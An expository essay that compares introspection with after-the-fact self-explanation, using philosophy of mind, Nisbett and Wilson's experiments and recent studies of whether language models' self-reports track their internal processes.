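# Post-hoc self-explanation versus introspection: do an agent's accounts of its behaviour track what produced it?

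## How does introspection differ from explaining oneself afterwards?

Introspection is learning about one's own mental states or processes by a route that outside observers lack. People use it, or believe they do, when they say what they feel, what they want and why they acted. A *self-report* is anything an agent says about its own states, reasons or behaviour, whether or not it comes from introspection. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of an act that the agent gives afterwards. It may draw on the process that produced the act, or it may be a sensible guess that the agent takes for knowledge. Psychologists call a sincere account *confabulation* when it is false or has no basis. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over how often people confabulate, and researchers have recently begun to ask the same about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and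 Claude.

Suppose a woman views a dozen flats, rents one, and tells a friend she chose it for the kitchen. The friend can't tell from her words how she arrived at that explanation.

### Four routes to the same sentence

She may have been aware of how she was deciding. In that case, she noticed while comparing the flats that her thoughts went back to the kitchen and that she accepted the small bedroom because of it, and she tells her friend this. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, a psychological study of choices such as which home to rent, compare this kind of awareness to hearing a song in one's head.

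A person can also infer from her own humming that a song is running through her head. The renter makes the same kind of inference if she looks back, sees that she asked for a second viewing only where the kitchen was good, and concludes that kitchens matter to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives a similar example of someone who learns that she likes Thai food by noticing that she drives across town to get it. A friend who came to the viewings could have drawn the same conclusion about the renter.

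The renter might instead consult a general theory of what people like in flats. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a guest who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, found the obvious answer, and then quickly checked that his worst enemies were not in the room. Similarly, the renter would check that the flat has a decent kitchen. Neither check involves examining what went on in the person's head at the time.

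Finally, she may have known for years that she cares about kitchens. She cooks every evening and has complained about every bad stove she ever owned, so she answers from that knowledge without thinking about this flat. This is easy to mistake for introspection because a stranger could not answer the same way. Nisbett and Wilson allow that a man who knows he loathes being slapped on the back by strangers may explain his irritation better than an onlooker would. He has *privileged access* in the sense of an advantage over an observer with the same outside evidence, but he has consulted a fact about his tastes that he could have written down the week before.

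If the kitchen did weigh most, all four routes lead to the same true statement. Only direct access is introspection of the process, so Nisbett and Wilson could hold that even people's correct reports about their decisions need not be introspective. Many ordinary explanations probably combine routes, as when someone half-remembers a moment at the sink and fills in the rest from a general belief about kitchens.

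### Product and process

Someone who says "I prefer this flat" is reporting a product of thought, whereas adding "mainly because of the kitchen" reports the process that led to it. She can be an authority on her preference while guessing at its origin. Nisbett and Wilson, though sceptical about reports of process, grant that people know what they are attending to and what they currently sense, and that they know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. They think this private knowledge helps explain why people also feel sure about how their minds work.

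Morris and colleagues separate two parts of the process that produces a choice. The first is a person's *decision weights*, the numbers for how much each attribute of the options counts in her choices. The second is the method that turns those weights into a choice. The renter might score each flat on every attribute and add up the weighted scores. Or she might take a shortcut and compare only the kitchens, in which case "the kitchen decided it" is true in the strongest sense.

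If she used the adding-up method, the sentence could mean two things. Suppose she gives the kitchen a weight of 5 and the rent a weight of 3, and marks each flat out of ten on both, with a high mark for a low rent. The flat she took scores 8 for its kitchen and 9 for its rent, and the runner-up scores 7 and 5. The kitchen then adds 5 × (8 − 7) = 5 points to the winner's lead, and the rent adds 3 × (9 − 5) = 12. The kitchen had the larger weight, but the rent added more to the lead. Anyone checking her report first has to settle which of these she meant.

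People can also mistake an intermediate step for the process that produced the result. Perhaps she pictured herself cooking for six while she stood in the flat, and she remembers and reports this accurately. The picture may still have followed from a liking she had already formed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an acquaintance who was sure he knew how he had just recalled his mother's maiden name: he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But the uncle's surname was an intermediate result, and he still couldn't explain how it had come to him.

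A decision process also has causes of its own. Suppose the owner had baked bread that morning, and the smell made the kitchen so attractive. The renter could be right that the kitchen weighed most in her deliberation and not know that the smell had affected her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on Nisbett and Wilson, argues that sceptics about introspection confuse the process with its causes, treating ignorance of what caused a decision process as failure to introspect the process. The objection is persuasive in the renter's case, but it is a weaker defence of ordinary explanations, because a friend who asks "why that one?" often wants to know about influences like the smell of bread too.

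### Fluency, plausibility, accuracy and grounding

A self-report is fluent if the agent gives it readily and in good order. It is plausible if it names a cause that people would expect to produce the behaviour. It is accurate if what it says is true, and grounded if it depends on the process it describes. These four properties tend to occur together, and listeners who notice that a report is fluent are inclined to assume it has the other three.

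Suppose the renter says the kitchen decided her choice. If both flats on her shortlist had identical kitchens, she could still say this fluently, but a friend who had seen both flats would not find it plausible. If the kitchens differed and the friend knows she loves to cook, the explanation is plausible but may still be inaccurate. She may have chosen the flat because her sister lives round the corner, and would have taken it even with a single hotplate. If the kitchen did weigh most, but she said so only because people generally like good kitchens, her report is accurate but not grounded, since she would have said the same if the light from the big windows had decided it.

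That last test is close to the definition used for language models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study, Lindsey (2026) requires that a description of an internal state depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. His example of accuracy without this grounding is a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. Accuracy is a separate requirement. If a renter's reports vary with her true decision weights but always understate the kitchen's weight by half, they are grounded but inaccurate.

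Applied to the flat, the test separates the routes like this:

| Route | What she consults | Could a companion at the viewings use it? | If the light had decided it this once, would she still say "the kitchen"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the deciding process | Her awareness of the choice as she made it | No | No |
| Inference from past choices | Which flats she revisited and which she refused | Yes | Probably, since one odd choice hardly alters a pattern |
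| General theory | What people like in flats | Yes | Yes |
| Stored knowledge of her tastes | Years of caring about kitchens | Only a companion who knows her well | Yes |

Inference from past choices is hard to classify. Suppose a person concludes from her past choices that kitchens matter to her. Her conclusion has some grounding, because if kitchens had never mattered to her, she would have chosen differently all along and drawn a different conclusion. But the preference shapes her conclusion only through behaviour that anyone could watch, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough for introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, accept that it is. On their "lightweight" definition, a language model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the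 state to the report, even when that process passes through the model's own visible output.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him, shows him the reading and asks whether he has a fever. He answers correctly, and his answer depends on the state of his body, but nobody would say he had introspected. For a process to count as introspection, they also require it to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Lindsey similarly excludes reports that a model could infer from its own earlier output.

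Comșa and Shanahan can point to respectable accounts on which people know their own minds in much the same way as they know other people's, so if we require machines to have privileged access to their own states, we may be requiring something that humans lack. But Song and colleagues have the better practical argument: if an outsider could get the same information as easily and reliably, we would gain little by asking the agent.

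### During the act, just after it, long after it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers mostly reserve "introspection" for current or very recent mental life, while in everyday speech a person may also "introspect" about why she left her partner last month. The narrower usage has a basis in how memory works. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that what a person can report depends on what is still in her short-term memory, which holds only a few items at a time.

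If the renter talks aloud while she compares two flats, she can voice what she is attending to at that moment. She will never be better placed to report her thinking, but her report is still limited. She can't voice steps that long practice has made automatic, because they leave nothing in short-term memory. And if her friend asks her to justify herself while she chooses, she has to attend to things she would otherwise have ignored, which can change the choice she is describing.

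Just after a renter decides on a flat, she still remembers some of what she attended to, and this helps her retrieve more. Later she has to search long-term memory, where a dozen similar viewings interfere with one another, and she may recall the kitchen of a different flat. In *'I would not have done that'*, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026) found that even when people reconstruct a decision only minutes old, they combine what they remember deciding with what they believe they would have decided and what they would decide now. If the renter has since discovered damp in the bedroom, she will find it hard to recall how much the bedroom counted in her decision.

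After a year, an explanation rests mostly on general beliefs. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped with delay, because people forget what was present and fill in factors from their theories. Research on emotion suggests a similar order. *Feeling and Thinking about It Are Two Different Things*, a work on the emotions of extreme sports, reports the psychologists Robinson and Clore's view that people prefer the most specific source they have: the current experience, then memory of the episode, then beliefs about that type of situation, then beliefs about themselves. In the flat example, the renter moves from direct access through memory towards general theory and stored self-knowledge, and she may not notice the change.

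The wording of the question can push her the same way. "What do you look for in a flat?" invites a generalisation even on the day of the viewing. Ericsson and Simon warn that people may answer such general questions from their ideas of how the task should be done. "What were you thinking when you stood in that one?" at least directs her to a particular memory. If she noticed at the time that the kitchen was swaying her, and remembers noticing it, her explanation a month later still draws on the process, so a delay alone doesn't make an account confabulated.

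### The same distinctions in language models

A *language model* is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer one small piece at a time, using the pieces it has already written to compute the next.

The *prompt* is the text a model receives before it answers, such as instructions, a question or the conversation so far. Changing one line of it is like showing the renter the same flat with a different kitchen.

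*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's adjustable values, so its effects last across conversations, whereas a prompt affects only its own conversation.

*Activations* are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with the input, even though the trained values stay fixed, and they are the closest thing a model has to the renter's thoughts during the viewing.

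A *written chain of reasoning* is text in which a model works through a problem before answering. It resembles a person thinking aloud, but it is output, just like the answer. Whether it describes the computation that produced the answer is an open question.

Comșa and Shanahan describe a self-explanation with little beyond fluency to support it. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed that during revision it had "read the poem aloud several times". A human poet might well have done so, but the model had no means of reading anything aloud before it replied. The list most likely came from human writing about writing in its training data, which makes it something like an explanation based on a general theory of how people write, without an actual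 episode of such writing behind it.

Some of the steps can be read more charitably. The claim to have chosen a rhyme scheme could correspond to the way the first couplet shaped the ones that followed. The claim to have adjusted the wording until it felt right might make sense for a model that writes a chain of reasoning first, which this one did not. A reader could check such a model's drafts for revisions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a text on language models that act as agents, notes that researchers have also asked whether these chains can count as self-reports of a model's inner states. The drafts alone cannot answer that question, because they record what the model wrote but not the activations that led it to write one line instead of another.

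## How could anyone know their own reasons?

Philosophers who write about self-knowledge mostly ask how a person knows what she currently believes, wants or feels. How she knows why she acted is a further question. The main accounts of self-knowledge differ in how far they explain knowledge of causes and in which mistakes they lead us to expect.

### Inner sense

John Locke thought that the mind perceives its own operations by something very like a sense. In the twentieth century, the philosopher David Armstrong developed this idea, describing introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For Armstrong, a pain and the awareness of that pain are separate states, connected by scanning. William Lycan holds a similar view, though he concedes that the comparison with the senses is imperfect. Noticing that one sees red doesn't add a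 second look to the look of the red thing.

Inner-sense theorists treat a mental state and the awareness of it as separate states, so one can occur without the other. A stroke, for example, could break the link between a pain and the awareness of it. They therefore expect introspection to resemble eyesight, which is reliable in ordinary conditions but sometimes wrong. Sydney Shoemaker objected that if this were so, someone could lose the inner sense completely, as people go blind, and stay rational. She would have to work out her beliefs from her own behaviour. One day she would see that it was raining while her behaviour suggested that she didn't believe it, and she would say "It's raining, but I don't believe it is." Shoemaker thought nobody who understood belief could say that. If she always managed to avoid saying it, he saw no reason to think she had lost anything.

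In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich describe how a scanner might work. Their "Belief Box" and "Desire Box" are labels for the different jobs beliefs and desires do in the mind. Suppose the renter's Belief Box holds "the kitchen is sunny". A monitoring mechanism copies this, puts "I believe that" in front, and places the result in the Belief Box. She now has a *second-order representation*, an internal state that represents another of her internal states. Nichols and Stich think such a mechanism would be trivial to build.

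Nichols and Stich distinguish detecting a mental state from reasoning about its effects. Detection would tell a person what she believes and wants, but not which belief or desire made her act. To work that out, they think, she uses the same theory of mind that she applies to everyone else. They therefore expect people to be mostly right about their present attitudes but to make mistakes about causes that stem from this theory. They explain Nisbett and Wilson's findings this way, arguing that the people in those studies were rarely wrong about having a belief but misjudged whether it had influenced them.

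According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Alvin Goldman objected that a simple copying mechanism leaves it unclear how people can tell a belief from a desire, or a strong desire from a weak one. The renter wants a good kitchen and a low rent. If the mechanism copies both desires, she can accurately report each one but still can't say which counted for more. A scanner that reported decision weights would have to register the strength of desires as well as their content.

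For language models, the inner-sense account sets the most demanding standard. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that researchers who credit models with a dedicated capacity to inspect their own states need an account of this kind. Everything a model writes depends on its activations, so that dependence alone is little evidence of introspection. A model uses its activations even when it labels a film review as hostile, which nobody calls introspection. Singh and colleagues ask for evidence that the model represents its states as well as using them, and they note that a model could satisfy an inferential account of self-knowledge much more easily.

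### Answering by looking at the world

Gareth Evans denied that people look inward when they say what they believe. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things, such as armies and treaties, as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. You answer the question about your mind by answering the question about the world. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because you look through the question about belief to its subject.

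Alex Byrne turned the idea into a rule: if P, believe that you believe that P. A person can apply it only after judging that P, and by then she does believe it, so the rule gives her a true belief about her own mind even though countless things are true that nobody believes. This works even when her judgement about the world is wrong. If the renter wrongly judges that the street is quiet, she will still be right that she believes it's quiet.

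So transparency predicts very few errors about present belief. It is less reliable for desire, where the matching rule would go from "this would be good" to "I want this". Many people judge that an early run would be good but don't want one, and someone who followed the rule would conclude that she wants everything she judges good. Transparency can also mislead a person about what she believed before she was asked, because if she works out her answer on the spot, she will report a new judgement that may differ from her earlier belief.

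If the renter answers the causal question, "Why did you take it?", by looking at the world, she will ask herself what is good about the flat and come up with the kitchen, the light and the rent. What decided her may well be on this list, but the list doesn't show which item it was. It may also be missing. If she signed because she was worn out after eleven viewings, she wouldn't discover that by examining the flat's merits, because her tiredness isn't one of them. Transparency explains how she can say what she now thinks of the flat. To know what caused her choice, she would need memory, a theory or one of the other routes.

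### Reading oneself like another person

Gilbert Ryle held in 1949 that people learn about their own minds largely from what they do, much as others learn about them, though he allowed for some private items, such as twinges and silent soliloquies. The psychologist Daryl Bem built his *self-perception theory* on the same idea. In this theory, people whose inner cues are weak or unclear infer their attitudes from their own behaviour and its circumstances, as an onlooker would. If so, an onlooker given the same information should make the same mistakes.

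Alison Gopnik drew support for an inferential view from child development. After an experimenter tricks them, young children often can't say what they wrongly believed a minute earlier. They learn to do so at about the age when they learn to recognise false beliefs in other people. Gopnik concluded that children acquire one theory of the mind and apply it to everyone, including themselves. She suggested that adults feel they see their own thoughts directly, much as a chess expert feels she simply sees that a move is strong, because both rely on theory they no longer notice.

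Nichols and Stich dispute how far the parallel extends, and they also ask what evidence people are supposed to infer their own thoughts from. Behaviour alone can't be enough, because people can sit still and then describe what they were thinking. In one study they cite, people judged whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. Afterwards they reported running through a stretch of the alphabet, and their response times correlated with the number of letters they recalled. An observer who saw only the answers would not have known which letters they had thought of.

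If the theorist adds private evidence, she has to say what it is. Gopnik's suggestion, a vague inner "Cartesian buzz", doesn't explain how people know that they want to spend Christmas in Paris. And if the private evidence consists of the beliefs and desires themselves, inference is unnecessary.

Peter Carruthers gives a more definite answer in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive...* (2011), which summarises his *interpretive sensory-access theory*. According to the theory, people have a single "mindreading" faculty for working out what anyone believes, wants or intends. When a person uses it on herself, it can draw on her inner speech and mental images as well as her visible behaviour. So if the renter hears herself think "oh, that kitchen", she has evidence that her friend lacks, but she interprets the words much as her friend would if she said them aloud.

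This makes the theory awkward to test. It is compatible with privileged access, since the renter could predict her choices better than her friend does simply because she has more to interpret. Her advantage would count against Carruthers only if she also predicted them better than an observer who had somehow received her inner speech and images.

### Carruthers's argument from confabulation

Carruthers's argument that people never have direct access to their own beliefs, which he also makes in *How we know our own minds* (2009), runs roughly as follows.

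1. People sometimes sincerely credit themselves with thoughts that they almost certainly never had.
2. Their mistakes parallel the mistakes people make about others. In these cases, then, they are interpreting themselves with the mindreading faculty.
3. They don't notice that they are interpreting, and it seems to them that they simply know.
4. The feeling of simply knowing is therefore no evidence of direct access on other occasions.
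5. Anyone who thinks that people sometimes introspect and sometimes interpret must explain when they do which. No such explanation fits the evidence, because people confabulate about ordinary thoughts even when they ought to have been paying attention.
6. The better explanation is that people interpret every time.

His main illustration comes from experiments in which students write essays in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenters lead some students to feel that they have chosen freely and others to feel that they have little choice. Afterwards, only the students who felt free report less opposition to the fees, even though their arguments are typically no better. Writing freely against their own view produces an unpleasant arousal, which fades once they express a milder opinion. Students will also relieve the discomfort by playing down the issue if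 they get the chance to do so first. When the experimenters begin by asking how important the issue is, students say that it hardly matters and then oppose the fees as firmly as ever.

Carruthers thinks these students try out possible answers, pick the one that makes them feel better, and take it for their opinion. If they could see their real opinion, they would know they were lying, and that should make them feel worse.

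The obvious weakness of this argument is that it generalises from some cases to all. A man who can't recall where he left his keys may work out where he must have put them and mistake the result for a memory, but that doesn't show that he never remembers where his keys are. In *Confabulation and Introspection* (2020), Adam Andreotta introduces an article in which he argues that neither the existence nor the pattern of confabulated reports rules out introspection of beliefs and intentions. It is harder to say how often people confabulate. *A Problem for Self-Knowledge* (2014) questions the comforting view that confabulation is rare, and we can't infer its rate in ordinary life from experiments designed to mislead people.

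In step 5, Carruthers fairly asks when people switch from one method to the other. Nichols and Stich partly answer this by saying that people detect their present attitudes and theorise about causes. But in the essay experiments, the students are mistaken about a present attitude. Nichols and Stich allow that a person's theory of mind can also produce beliefs about her present attitudes, and that these beliefs may be wrong and conflict with the monitoring mechanism's output. They don't specify which of the two then guides what she says, so their account allows for the students' mistake but doesn't explain when to expect it.

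The students in the essay experiments may really have changed their minds before they answered. Carruthers denies this because he sees no plausible way for a question about a belief to produce a new one. But on the transparency account, people ordinarily answer such a question by reconsidering the subject itself. The student reconsiders whether fees should rise, his discomfort influences his conclusion, and he accurately reports what he has just come to think. Testing whether the new opinion lasts and guides what he does later could help decide between the two readings. Without that test, the experiments are weaker evidence for step 1 than Carruthers needs.

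Step 3 is also open to doubt. In *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, Fiala and Nichols (2009) point out that people in typical confabulation cases have low confidence in what they say about themselves, whereas people who seem to be introspecting are sure of it. If that holds generally, confidence might help distinguish confabulation from introspection, though a single confident confabulator would show that it can't do so perfectly.

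A philosopher's comment on Carruthers's 2011 essay raises a more abstract objection. Suppose I hear myself think "fees should not go up" and infer that I believe it. I seem to need some reason to trust that my inner speech matches my beliefs, and I could hardly have checked this without some other access to them. Carruthers can reply that interpretation need not involve reasoning from premises. We understand a friend's sentence without first proving that she usually means what she says, and he thinks we understand our own inner speech just as automatically, with even less inclination to question it.

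On balance, the argument shows that people interpret themselves more often than they realise, and that feeling certain doesn't settle whether they have done so. It doesn't show that interpretation is their only way of knowing their own reasons.

### Reasons that the agent settles

"Why did you take that flat?" can also be a request for a justification. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), used this sense of "Why?" to identify intentional actions as those for which we can ask the agent her reason for acting. Someone who answers such a request is speaking less as an observer reporting on her own mind than as the person responsible for the decision.

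Richard Moran develops this idea for belief, desire and intention. He argues that when someone asks us what we intend, we normally think about what to do and come to a decision. Since people normally intend what they have decided to do, we can then state our intention correctly without searching for one that already existed. Like Evans, Moran thinks we answer by looking at the world, but he adds that doing so settles the answer.

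On the agency account, while the renter is still choosing, she has an authority about her reasons that her friend can't have. If she concludes "I'll take it, for the kitchen", she doesn't have to wait and see what she signs, and if all goes well, her conclusion helps cause her to sign. The account therefore explains how people can know some causes of their behaviour, namely those that depend on their decisions. It predicts mistakes when people don't act on their decisions, as when the renter decides to take the cheap flat but signs for the pretty one.

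After the lease is signed, the account helps much less, because the renter can no longer decide what moved her in March, only whether a good kitchen justifies the rent. Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) pointed out that a person can have a reason for an act, and perform the act, without having done it for that reason. Suppose the renter knew that the flat had a fine kitchen and that her sister lived round the corner. Both facts justify her choice, but if only one of them moved her, she won't find out which by weighing their merits again.

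A friend looking for a flat for her next year will need to know what caused her choice in March, so that he can judge whether she would accept a worse kitchen in the same street. An agency theorist who says the question was never about causes protects her authority by changing the question. Her answer may commit her to caring about kitchens from now on, but it can't change why she chose the flat.

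Sandis takes a middle position in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*. He accuses psychologists of confusing the considerations on which people act with the other factors that move them. He argues that people often name the considerations correctly while remaining largely unaware of why these counted as reasons for them. That seems right about the renter who acted on the kitchen and never noticed the smell of bread. But "acted on" has to mean more than "had in mind and approved of", or the sister would qualify just as well as the kitchen. With that stronger meaning, people can be wrong about what they acted on, so their accounts need checking.

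The demand for justification may itself produce errors. According to *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, people confabulate because they want to have met a rational person's obligation to be able to explain her attitudes by her reasons for them. If so, mistaken explanations should lean towards respectable reasons. A purely inferential account predicts slightly different mistakes. A shopper who applied common psychology to herself would readily blame her full trolley on having missed lunch, because everyone knows that hungry people buy too much food. If she felt she had to justify the full trolley, she would instead say she was planning ahead.

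### Is present experience any safer?

Even Carruthers thinks people can directly introspect their inner speech and images. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, doubts that they do even this well. He grants that not knowing why you chose a pair of socks is different from not knowing what you are experiencing as you look at them, but he argues that people get both badly wrong.

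The eye picks out shape and colour precisely only in a central region of one or two degrees, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Yet most people Schwitzgebel has asked think they see a fairly wide area clearly at any one moment, perhaps a square foot of the desk in front of them. In a demonstration he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, people keep their eyes on a point ahead, hold a playing card they haven't looked at off to one side at arm's length, and move it slowly towards the centre. They laugh at how close it has to come before they can tell a jack from a queen.

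The card tests eyesight, and Schwitzgebel admits that experience might be richer than the eye's current input. So he also asks people to attend to the parts of a scene they are not looking at. Most then agree that the clear area is tiny and that they had been wrong about it. He suspects they made the mistake because they had checked objects one at a time, looking at the stapler and then the pen, and finding each one clear when they looked at it.

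Someone who asks herself about her reasons could make a similar mistake. When the renter wonders whether the kitchen mattered, it seems important because she is thinking about it. The light might have seemed just as important if she had wondered about that instead.

Defenders of introspection point to cases where a serious mistake is hard to imagine, such as a sharp pain or a bright red object in plain view. Schwitzgebel accepts these cases but says that generalising from such favourable examples is unfair. A better reply is that, in his own example, people corrected their first reports by introspecting again with better instructions, so introspection seems able to repair some of its own errors. Schwitzgebel answers that if the later reports are the wrong ones, introspection has still failed, and he sees no robust evidence that training makes people reliable. That is a good reason to distrust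 a casual report, but if instructions can make a report better, how much we should trust it depends partly on how and when we ask.

In *Introspection, What?* (2011), Schwitzgebel argues that most introspective judgments come from several processes at once, and that the mixture varies from case to case. If so, more than one of the four accounts may apply to the same self-report, and a particular mistake may show which process the person relied on.

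| Theory | Source of the report | Expected pattern of error |
|---|---|---|
| Inner sense | A mechanism that monitors present states | Occasional misreadings of present states; for Nichols and Stich, theory-driven mistakes about causes |
| Transparency | The person's view of the matter in question | Few errors about present belief; today's verdict in place of an earlier one; causes that are no merit of the option go unmentioned |
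| Inference | Behaviour and circumstances, and for Carruthers also inner speech and images | The same mistakes that an observer with the same evidence would make |
| Agency | The person's own decision about what to think or do | Mistakes where conduct escapes the decision; after the act, good reasons in place of the operative one |

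## What did Nisbett and Wilson show?

The essay experiments that Carruthers relies on belong to a literature that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed in 1977 for evidence about self-knowledge. Other psychologists had already suggested that people are conscious only of the results of their thinking, but they were generalising from research on perception and memory, where nobody expects much insight. People can't say how they judge distance, for example. Nisbett and Wilson wanted evidence about judgements and choices. They also wanted to explain why people who have no idea how they retrieved a name will answer readily when asked why they took a job.

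Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't say accurately how a particular stimulus affected a judgement or choice. They proposed that people who try to say so may be judging how plausible a cause the stimulus would be, using theories they mostly share with those around them, rather than consulting a memory of the process. They also concluded that people are sometimes right about their reasons, but only because the shared theory happens to fit the case. A man who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will give the correct reason, but so would anyone else who had heard about the blow. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, we can't tell whether people introspect just by counting how often their explanations are correct.

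### Evidence from older experiments

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The room was full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. Whenever someone found a solution, Maier asked for a different one. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord, swing it like a pendulum, and catch it while holding the other. Most people hadn't found it after several minutes, so Maier casually set one of the cords swinging. They then typically found it within 45 seconds. When Maier immediately asked how the idea had come to them, some said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees.

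Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third reported noticing and using the hint. Before giving some people the hint, Maier had twirled a weight on a cord, a cue he had found didn't help anyone. All of these people credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. Nisbett and Wilson therefore doubted that even those who reported the hint had introspected. Their suspicion is fair but unproven, since people with no decoy to distract them might really have remembered the hint. Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that people may find spatial reasoning unusually hard to put into words.

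Nisbett had received similar answers in his own research. He and Stanley Schachter gave people increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first taken a dummy pill, believing that it would cause palpitations, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. The pill-takers tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame these symptoms only on the shocks, presumably because they blamed the pill. Yet only three of the twelve pill-takers said they had made any such connection. A typical participant suggested that he had got used to shocks by building radios as a boy. When the experimenter explained the theory, participants typically said that many people probably did reason that way, but that they had not.

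Nisbett and Wilson argue that participants' beliefs about the pill somehow affected their behaviour, even if the researchers were wrong about the reasoning it set off, and that participants hardly mentioned the pill.

They also describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman, who collected high-school students' opinions on thirty issues, including busing children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in groups of four. Three agreed with one another, and the fourth secretly worked for the experimenters and argued for the opposite view. Most of those who had favoured busing ended up against it. Goethals and Reckman then asked the students what they had originally thought, warning them that the answers would be checked. On average, these students recalled having been against busing all along, which is the mistake about earlier beliefs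 that the transparency account predicts.

### Detergent, stockings and a teacher's accent

Nisbett and Wilson worried that such experiments, many of which involved elaborate deception, might not resemble daily life. So they ran small studies of ordinary judgements. In each, they varied one part of a situation, measured whether it made a difference, and asked people whether it had. Wilson and Nisbett published four of these experiments in more detail in 1978.

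In one study, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs, such as "ocean–moon", and later did a word-association task in which they named, for example, a detergent. Memorising the eight relevant pairs raised the average frequency of the target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When asked to explain their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could recall nearly all of the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

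When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson checked this by calculating an "awareness ratio", the number of students who reported an influence divided by the estimated number whom the pairs had influenced. Suppose 20 of 100 students who memorised "ocean–moon" say "Tide", and 10 of 100 who didn't memorise it also say "Tide". The pair then accounts for about 10 answers, so if 5 students report an influence, the ratio is 50%. The actual ratios varied by target word, from 0%, where nobody reported an influence, to 244%, where more than twice as many students reported one as the pairs had probably influenced.

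In the example, half of the students who say "Tide" after memorising the pair would have said it anyway, so a student who mentions his mother's detergent may well be right. Stafford (2014), in *The perspectival shift*, makes this point more generally about experiments on unconscious influence. A factor can reliably shift a group's average and still be a minor influence on each person's choice, and nobody can report every minor influence. Nisbett and Wilson admit that their participants may often have been right that something else mattered more.

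Their best-known study grew out of a failed attempt to influence shoppers by changing the smell of some garments, during which they noticed that position mattered instead. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had any effect, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. In a companion study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns and also favoured the one on the right.

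Another experiment tested the *halo effect*, in which a general impression of a person affects judgements of his particular qualities. Participants watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. In one version he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other he was rigid and distrustful of his students. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most people who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Both groups denied that how much they liked him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version had cause and effect backwards, insisting that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

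People also reported influences that hadn't occurred. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib, but the omission made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact. Yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted that it would. Nisbett and Wilson found reasonably accurate reports only once, when most viewers of an out-of-focus film correctly said the poor focus hadn't affected their ratings of it.

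Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose the situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. They add that they chose badly, as most of the stimuli they expected to matter had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect turned out to matter. This fits their argument rather well, since it means that two psychologists' theories about causes were no better than the participants'. But the situations still weren't a fair sample of daily life, so we can't use the studies to estimate how often ordinary explanations are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson also allow that the stocking shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

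### Comparing participants with outsiders

A mistaken report might still come from faulty introspection. To find out where the reports came from, Nisbett and Wilson compared them with outsiders' guesses. The psychologists Latané and Darley had already made a similar comparison in their research on emergencies. They found that the more people overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure, the less likely any one of them is to help. Participants persistently denied that the presence of others had influenced them. People who had only heard the experiments described also said that the presence of others would make no difference.

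Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows built a whole experiment around this comparison, which psychologists call the actor–observer test. Women read a long portfolio about someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five things:

- whether the portfolio described her as physically attractive
- whether it described superb academic credentials
- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
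- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the reader expected to meet her

The participants then rated how much they liked the applicant, how sympathetic and flexible they thought she would be with clients, and how intelligent she seemed. Finally, they said how each factor had influenced each rating.

The observers never saw a portfolio. They answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was quite attractive would affect how much they liked her. They served as an *observer control*, a comparison group that has only outside evidence about the case.

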